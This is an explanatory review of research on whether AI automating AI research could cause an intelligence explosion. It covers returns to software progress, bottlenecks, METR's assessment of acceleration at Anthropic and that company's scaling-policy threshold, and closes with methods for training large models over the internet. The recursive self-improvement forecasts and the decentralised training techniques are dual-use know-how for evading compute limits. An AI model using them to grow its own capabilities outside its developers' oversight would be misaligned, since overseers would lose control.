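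The forecast assumes that people never pause the work to check it. It also assumes that compute and labour have an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means a shortage of experiments slows research but doesn't cap it. The forecast applies only once AI has automated all AI research. Forecasters asked in August 2025 about AI progress in general were more cautious. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) gave 8%.

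### Waiting for training runs

Each cycle of self-improvement includes a training run. If every run took three months, progress could not keep accelerating, no matter how quickly new ideas came.

Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, the laboratory could cut a two-month training run to about 20 days and still give the next model the benefit of a tenfold gain. Some improvements, such as better prompts or short additional training, don't need a new model.

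Davidson and Houlden estimate that having to shorten training runs slows acceleration only slightly. In a typical acceleration, the pace of progress doubles after software has doubled five times. If training runs must halve in length whenever the pace doubles, it takes six software doublings instead, because one is used to shorten the runs. This hardly changes their probability estimates.

The length of training runs at the start matters more. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, considers laboratories whose training runs are still long when the acceleration begins. It estimates that with an initial run of 100 days, the explosion would take about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in all but extreme cases. With an initial run of 30 days, it would take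 about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. Retraining could therefore stretch an explosion from a few months to most of a year, but progress would still accelerate.

### A million researchers at once

Shorter runs help only if researchers can use the time saved. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress 23% faster, whether the laboratory starts with a hundred or a hundred million. A millionfold increase, about 20 doublings, would make progress 64 times as fast, and adding more researchers would always speed it up further.

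Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any given time there must be a limit to how fast technology can improve, however many researchers work on it. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, and some of those steps have to wait for others. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI who also worked on the Cunningham paper, thinks AI research is limited in two such ways. Many experiments contain long chains of calculations, each depending on the last, and a million researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another and combine what they find.

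He treats the ability to divide and coordinate research as a technology that can itself improve, as when Anthropic developed software for teams of AI agents. What happens after automation depends on how fast this ability improves. If it keeps pace with the number of effective researchers, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

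An explosion then still requires a return to research above 1, but that alone is no longer enough. Trammell doesn't claim that coordination will be the limit in practice. Copies of an AI can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing people with AI could greatly increase how many researchers can usefully work together. AI researchers might also get smarter, not just more numerous. AIs currently think too much alike, but future teams could be designed to think in more varied ways than human teams do.

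Nobody has measured where the limit lies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small version of GPT-2 train faster, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment at METR on that same problem. Agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while paying people kept producing gains at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed. This is weak evidence against large teams of agents, because the agents' curve came from a single run and doesn't show whether progress slowed because of crowding or because the easy ideas had run out. Trammell wants to test which it is.

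### Running short of data

AI needs examples as well as compute to learn to do research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that many of these examples don't exist yet. He spoke to the news site Transformer for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Much of what a good researcher knows is unwritten, such as how to coordinate dozens of projects or keep a huge computing cluster running. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks it would take months to gather enough recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Such delays could add up to several years.

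Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training environments (simulated tasks that reward a model for doing well) for AI laboratories. He told Transformer that expert labour limits how many environments his company can make. For example, he said, there are only so many top specialists to hire for training models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects models to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

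Davidson answers that AI could learn to need less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so learning can clearly be much more efficient. If AI researchers found a learning method that good, they might need only a little real-world data to check that it worked outside the computer. Laboratories also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects money to solve much of the problem.

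Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the software loop doesn't need an ever-growing supply of compute or data, because better software gets the same capability from less of both. The loop does need better data, which laboratories now get from people and which AI will have to make for itself once it surpasses them. Forethought expects the need for better data to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce data of better than human quality.

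Reed's strongest examples come from running organisations and making chips, while Davidson's case is strongest for code and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress in algorithms can accelerate as long as AI improves at the narrow skills needed to design them. With a shortage of data about medicine or factory work, AI would still become extraordinarily good at improving its own training, though progress in those fields would stay slow. A shortage of data about research judgement would be more serious, because it would weaken AI's ability to improve itself.

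### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that models are improving their successors but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that friction will use up much of each gain, and that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

Part of the friction is that agents are best at improving one number, such as the error on a test set, but building a leading model means balancing many goals at once. In his experience, most of the difficulty of training a model after pretraining is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a set of methods for choosing a model's design automatically, but it never changed his job.

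Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow ability could produce a brief spurt of growth. In their example, training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient. The early improvements would look like the start of an explosion, but further ones would add little once the other process accounted for nearly all the remaining compute.

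Lambert also doubts that adding more agents will keep helping. A researcher may gain a lot by moving from one agent to three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same trouble, since copies of similar models tend to suggest similar ideas. This is close to Trammell's argument, though Lambert is more confident that the limit is near. He adds that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, but he thinks this will cause only minor delays.

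Later evidence has weakened one part of the essay. Lambert said intuition would keep top researchers ahead, but by October Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts on the TasteVal problems. Those problems each had a clear score, though, and Lambert already expected AI to do well at that kind of work. His prediction also isn't precise enough to conflict with the formula. Friction lowers r or e, but progress still accelerates if their product stays above 1. Losing 30% of every gain would stop the acceleration if the product were 1.2, but not if it were 2.

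### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

In most of these models, a gain in ability is interchangeable with running more copies. Taken literally, this means that enough first-year students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

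An explosion needs fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour the chips can run. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers, and AI can do half of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, with his main estimate of how well one task can replace another, unlimited AI labour would make research at most 5.9 times as productive, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. But if the chips could run only the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, research could become at most 21 times as productive, whatever share of the tasks AI could do.

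Efficiency and capability each have their own return, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. After removing the progress that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

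He then varied all the inputs within the range of published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. That figure depends on how he chose the ranges and on a model that leaves things out, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

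On these estimates, the obstacle for future AI researchers is more likely to be the pace of decline in the compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance than whether models can do something new, though new abilities usually get more attention in benchmarks. That pace is poorly measured. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, but the part of pretraining progress that doesn't depend on larger scale grew only about 9% a year. With fixed hardware, the second figure could be more relevant, and it would put the return on efficiency near 0.1.

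Tadepalli's growth rate for research effort counts only people, and leaving out experimental compute makes his estimate more favourable to an explosion. If experimental compute, which is growing about 3.3-fold a year, made up half of research effort, the return on efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. He also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers will have much better research taste than any human, which would make an explosion more likely. His model never reaches full automation, whereas Forethought's starts there.

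The main estimates of r are close to the threshold, even though they measure somewhat different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining efficiency against all research inputs | 1 | None given |
| Eth and Davidson | All software, with hardware fixed | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | All software, after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
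| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Every range includes values above and below 1. The estimates also share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. On present evidence, the chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration is close to 50%.

### If hardware can grow too

Nobody expects hardware to stay fixed. In March 2025, Forethought estimated how likely each of its three feedback loops was to accelerate once AI had taken over the work, ignoring obstacles such as regulation or war.

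| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Months to train a model | About 50% | — | About 10^12-fold |
| Better chip designs | Many months to make new chips | About 65% | About 75% | About 10^6-fold |
| More chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 90% | About 10^5-fold, using energy on Earth |

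Chip design gets a higher probability than software because each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in computing speed per dollar. Forethought expects a lower return when only the thinking speeds up and physical limits get closer, but still more than one doubling per doubling of research. Factories get an even higher probability because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots would add to that.

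So the loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. If software alone couldn't accelerate AI progress, progress could still accelerate later, over years, as new factories produced better chips. That would give other countries and companies more time to respond. It would also involve the whole chip supply chain, whereas a software explosion could happen inside one company.

Revenue can add hardware sooner. A better model earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their condition, so the software loop no longer has to reach 1 alone. On their calibration it reaches 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for the economic loops to supply. A point on the index counts the same whether it comes from algorithms or training compute, so each point would have to raise the company's compute budget by 0.44/6.5, or about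 7%. Over the same 16 points, the budget would have to nearly triple.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and those 16 points took less than two years, so the combined loop may already be near the threshold. The comparison is loose because revenue also grew as more people heard about AI and found uses for it, and because companies have paid for much of their compute with investors' money. An open project that gives its model away would get little of this revenue but could still benefit from better algorithms.

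The calculation also assumes that more money buys proportionally more chips. One company can do this by outbidding the others, but together they can buy only what the factories produce. They also need data centres to house the chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

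## Has AI already sped up AI research, and how much of the credit belongs to compute?

The finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining relies partly on Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity. METR had closer access to the evidence. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

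Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

### How METR measured the acceleration

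METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, and it did not try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety, so METR did not verify that split.

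The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends partly on unreleased models, which METR could place on the timeline by the day most employees got access to them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with progress at the same pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

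The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later acceleration look larger than it was. The published benchmarks are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a nearly threefold one, and METR's central estimate depends heavily on evidence that the public can't see.

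METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It also saw no significant shortage of experimental compute over that period, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post on the assessment. Yet one employee said that researchers were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Both can be true if Anthropic expects to get more chips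 as its researchers need them. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much the forecast depends on getting more chips.

### What Anthropic's staff hand over to AI

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said, through emoji reactions, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if staff were working 12 times as fast, models might be improving only twice as fast.

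Anthropic had published more systematic figures a few months earlier. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

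Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold gain in real training is unlikely.

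In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

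Judgement about what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models for a better next step. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. When the researcher's choice was strong, models beat it only about 20% of the time. These results are consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

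In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic published a snapshot of that share, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates compute. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

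### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and researchers are only one input to progress. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculated what the eightfold rise in code might mean for research as a whole. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a simple production function is

research output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5.

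If a researcher produces eight times the code and nothing else changes, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The overall gain stays close to threefold whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work, but the coding speedup needed to produce that much code differs. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough.

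Research also needs experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

On the same compute, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Capabilities rise by less again, because they also depend on training compute. If algorithms contributed half of past progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, capabilities improve

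0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 = 1.4 times as fast.

The next table sets these estimates beside the ones from polls and benchmarks.

| Measure | Gain | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8× | Second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Staff's estimate of their own output | 4× | March 2026 | People judge their own speed badly |
| Staff's estimate of their own speed | 12× | October 2026 | Informal poll |
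| Researcher output, calculated from code | 2.8× | Second quarter of 2026 | Assumes that AI's code is as useful as human code |
| Research speed on the same compute | 1.8× | Second quarter of 2026 | Depends on assumed exponents |
| Growth in benchmark capability | About 2× | October 2026 | Says little about open-ended work |

Kwa's own central estimate is that AI has multiplied researcher output by 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range reduces the gain in researcher output to about twofold. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write, such as a complete second version of a statistical analysis to check one number. On the other hand,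 the calculation counts only AI's help with code.

Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work have a poor record. Developers in the same trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

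Randomly assigning AI models to people avoids much of this trouble. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

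### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's research work caused the change, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

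Anthropic's public statements have moved steadily towards the threshold. In April 2026, it said that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling. By August, it reported a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the unpublished version of that month's risk report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

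Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she takes METR's twofold estimate to meet the first condition and its judgement about AI's share to meet the second. That is reasonable given the central estimates. But the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR's baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch.

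Cotra reasons in the opposite direction from Kwa, working out how much AI must be helping researchers if capabilities really are improving twice as fast. If algorithms and training compute each contributed half of past progress, and training compute has not sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about METR's figures, she uses a range of two to three times.

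Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so their labour must have grown by more than the two- to threefold gain in algorithms. Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so the required gain in labour is the square of this, or four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, though she calls it very uncertain.

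A tenfold gain in this sense means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Greenblatt uses a similar definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where he doubts that Anthropic's models were giving even a fourfold gain.

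Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate rests on one year of data on Anthropic, which can't distinguish compounding acceleration from a single jump in research speed, like the one that produces most of the gain in Forethought's simulations.

### Dividing the credit between AI and chips

Cotra's squaring step assumes that researchers got no more experimental compute than the old trend would have given them. Tadepalli disputes this, arguing that if AI lets researchers produce more ideas worth testing, Anthropic has a strong incentive to increase its research compute to match. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute.

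He uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also uses K times as much research compute as it otherwise would have. Research then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%, whatever the value of K. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. In Barlark's summary, AI accounts for 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% of the acceleration and research compute for 0.8 × 0.45 = 36%, while 20% remains unexplained.

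The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on research compute growing as much as labour did. Tadepalli infers that growth from Anthropic's incentives, assuming that each extra chip-hour costs the company the same as the last. He concedes that this assumption is probably false. A company that wants many more chips quickly may have to outbid others for them, or divert them from training or from serving paying customers.

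The same formula shows how much this matters. Suppose Anthropic buys compute until the last chip-hour costs as much as the progress it brings is worth, and values every unit of progress equally. If doubling research compute multiplies the cost of a further chip-hour by 2^ε, the company increases its research compute by a factor of

K^(0.55/(0.55 + ε)).

With constant costs, ε is zero and compute grows K-fold, as Tadepalli assumes. The table gives the results when AI makes labour four times as productive.

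| Rise in the cost of a further chip-hour when research compute doubles | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share after multiplying by METR's 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4× | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8× | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0× | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 1.6× | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 1.5× | 81% | 64% |
| No extra compute at any price | 1× | 100% | 80% |

Tadepalli's main claim is that AI's share is below 50%. With these exponents, this fails if the cost rises by more than about 15% with each doubling, which seems modest in a market short of chips. He instead stresses that costs would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80%, which matches the fifth row before the final multiplication. So compute probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, but the case that it deserves more than AI's labour is much weaker.

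Other assumptions give compute more of the credit. Tadepalli finds that if labour and compute are complements, as the employee's remark about bottlenecks suggests, AI's share stays below 75% even when costs rise fourfold with each doubling. The exponent for labour may also be too high. Compute makes up an estimated 59 to 75% of research spending, so if companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent is only 0.25 to 0.41. With constant costs, AI's share of the acceleration would then be 20 to 33%.

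A record of Anthropic's research compute would settle much of this, because compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than its old trend. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total spending grew about fourfold a year throughout, with no obvious surge, but research could have taken a larger share.

Part of the disagreement is about what "credit" means. Suppose AI made labour 2.5 times as productive and Anthropic responded by using 2.5 times as much research compute. Research would speed up 2.5-fold, compared with only 1.7-fold without the extra compute, so compute would seem to deserve much of the credit. But if Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made it worth buying, none of the speedup would have happened without AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may, for this reason, have credited AI with the effects of extra compute.

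On his reading, AI also need not be helping each researcher as much. If research compute grew in step with labour, algorithms would improve two to three times as fast with two to three times the labour, rather than Cotra's four to nine times. A two- to threefold increase in labour is close to Kwa's 2.5 for the second quarter and far below the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls.

The distinction could decide whether the second condition of Anthropic's threshold is met, since the policy excludes acceleration that comes from compute. For a group with a fixed cluster, how the credit is divided makes no practical difference. If a rented model makes its researchers four times as productive, Greenblatt's formula gives a 2.1-fold increase in research speed. A laboratory that can also quadruple its research compute gets the full fourfold increase with the same model.

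## Can a large model be trained over the internet?

Decentralised training would let a group that can't buy more chips use the ones its members already own. This is difficult because in ordinary training the machines share their results after every batch of text.

The usual method is data parallelism. Every machine holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch. It uses that part to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers for how to change each parameter so that the model predicts the text better. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. They can't start the next batch until the average arrives, and the gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters.

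Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on connections that upload 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical speed for a home. If each machine sends and receives 32 bits for every parameter, one update takes

2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. The full run needs about 235,000 updates, so it would last about 5,000 years, and the chips would sit idle for nearly all of that time.

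Training smaller models this way was possible much earlier. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 volunteer run that took 22 days on consumer hardware and would have taken over three months on a standard machine with eight data-centre chips. Long wrote in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that most people still thought decentralised training of large models was infeasible, though researchers had trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200 Mbps connections at about half the normal speed. Long works at Pluralis Research, which builds systems for this kind of training.

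### Sharing less, and less often

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, lets each participant, or node, train alone for many batches before sharing anything. A node can be one machine or a small cluster. All the nodes start from the same parameters, train on different text for perhaps 100 batches, and then send only the total change in their parameters. The software averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back for the next round. Each update also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than just averaging the copies.

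In the original tests, nodes could go up to 500 batches between synchronisations with only a small loss in quality, cutting the data they sent 500-fold. But the nodes' copies of the model diverge between synchronisations, so the loss grows with the number of nodes. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute of an ordinary run, though this extrapolates a long way from eight nodes. The estimate is also based on the number of nodes rather than chips, so ten universities with 64 chips each should lose much less than 640 people with one chip each.

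Nodes can also send smaller updates. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the data to a quarter. For a model with 10 billion parameters, sending one update over a 60 Mbps connection then takes

10 × 10^9 × 8 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 1,330 seconds,

or about 22 minutes. Rounding makes the updates less accurate, and leaving out the smaller numbers makes them less accurate still. To limit the damage, each node keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later updates.

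SparseLoCo, a successor to DiLoCo, combines these techniques. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction.

The remaining remedy is for nodes to communicate while they compute. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and synchronises them at different times, so the connection never carries the whole model at once. A node keeps training while a piece is in transit and merges that piece when it arrives a few batches later. Short delays barely affect the model's quality. Epoch AI estimates that combining this with DiLoCo's local training and 4-bit updates reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold.

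The table applies these methods to the 10-billion-parameter example. Its figure for computing speed comes from INTELLECT-1, a model of that size from the company Prime Intellect. INTELLECT-1 was trained on nodes of eight H100s, which took about 38 minutes to process 100 batches.

| Method | Time to upload one update at 60 Mbps | Computing time between updates | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
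| Every batch, 32 bits | 89 minutes | 23 seconds | 0.4% |
| Every 100 batches, 32 bits | 89 minutes | 38 minutes | 30% |
| Every 100 batches, 8 bits | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 63% |
| Every 100 batches, 4 bits | 11 minutes | 38 minutes | 77% |
| Every 100 batches, 146-fold compression | 37 seconds | 38 minutes | 98% |
| Every 100 batches, 8 bits, sent during training | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | Nearly 100% |

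INTELLECT-1 used 8-bit updates every 100 batches. Its nodes had faster connections than a typical home, so each synchronisation took seven or eight minutes.

The table leaves out downloads, which can take longer than uploads. With SparseLoCo, each node downloads every other node's update, so its downloads grow with the number of nodes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way by up to 20 nodes. It reports that synchronising took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, with uploads limited to 110 Mbps and downloads to 500 Mbps.

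These figures are inconsistent. At 146-fold compression, each update is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Downloading 19 others at 500 Mbps takes about ten minutes. At those speeds, the nodes would have spent a little over 60% of their time computing, instead of the reported 94.5%. The reported time would make more sense if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times as fast.

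### Splitting the model's layers

With all these methods, each node still needs enough memory for the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 8.6 billion parameters needs nearly 140 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card has. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each machine only some of the layers. One machine passes its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers, and corrections travel back the same way.

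Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how they used this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model of that size, in May and June 2026. They divided its 32 layers into seven stages and ran several copies of each stage. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, each stage produces 5,120 numbers per token, which comes to 671 million bits at 32 bits per number. Sending these numbers at 200 Mbps would take 3.4 seconds, while a middle stage computes them in about 0.3 seconds.

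To shrink the data, the team built the model so that about 50 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct all 5,120. This restriction cut the traffic 100-fold, and in the middle stages sending the data typically took half as long as computing. But it left the model with 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion in an unrestricted version. The restriction did not slow learning in tests on models with about 1 billion parameters. The team has not published a comparison with an unrestricted model at full size.

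The copies of each stage also have to stay in agreement, so every 20 steps they average 5% of their parameters in the background. Each parameter is therefore averaged once every 400 steps. The run processed 63% as many tokens as an ordinary H100 cluster with the same rated computing speed would have.

Pipeline parallelism should get easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a model doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Pipeline parallelism also lets contributors train a model without any of them holding all of it. Pluralis wants to use this to stop anyone from extracting the full set of parameters, so that the value of a model stays with the people who trained it. Such a model would not be open-weight, even though it would be a collective product.

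### Reinforcement learning and separate experiments

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work consists of writing answers. A node downloads the current model, writes several answers to a problem and sends back the text. At four bytes per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens is 40 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbps connection can upload in about 5 milliseconds. The nodes writing answers don't need to exchange anything with each other.

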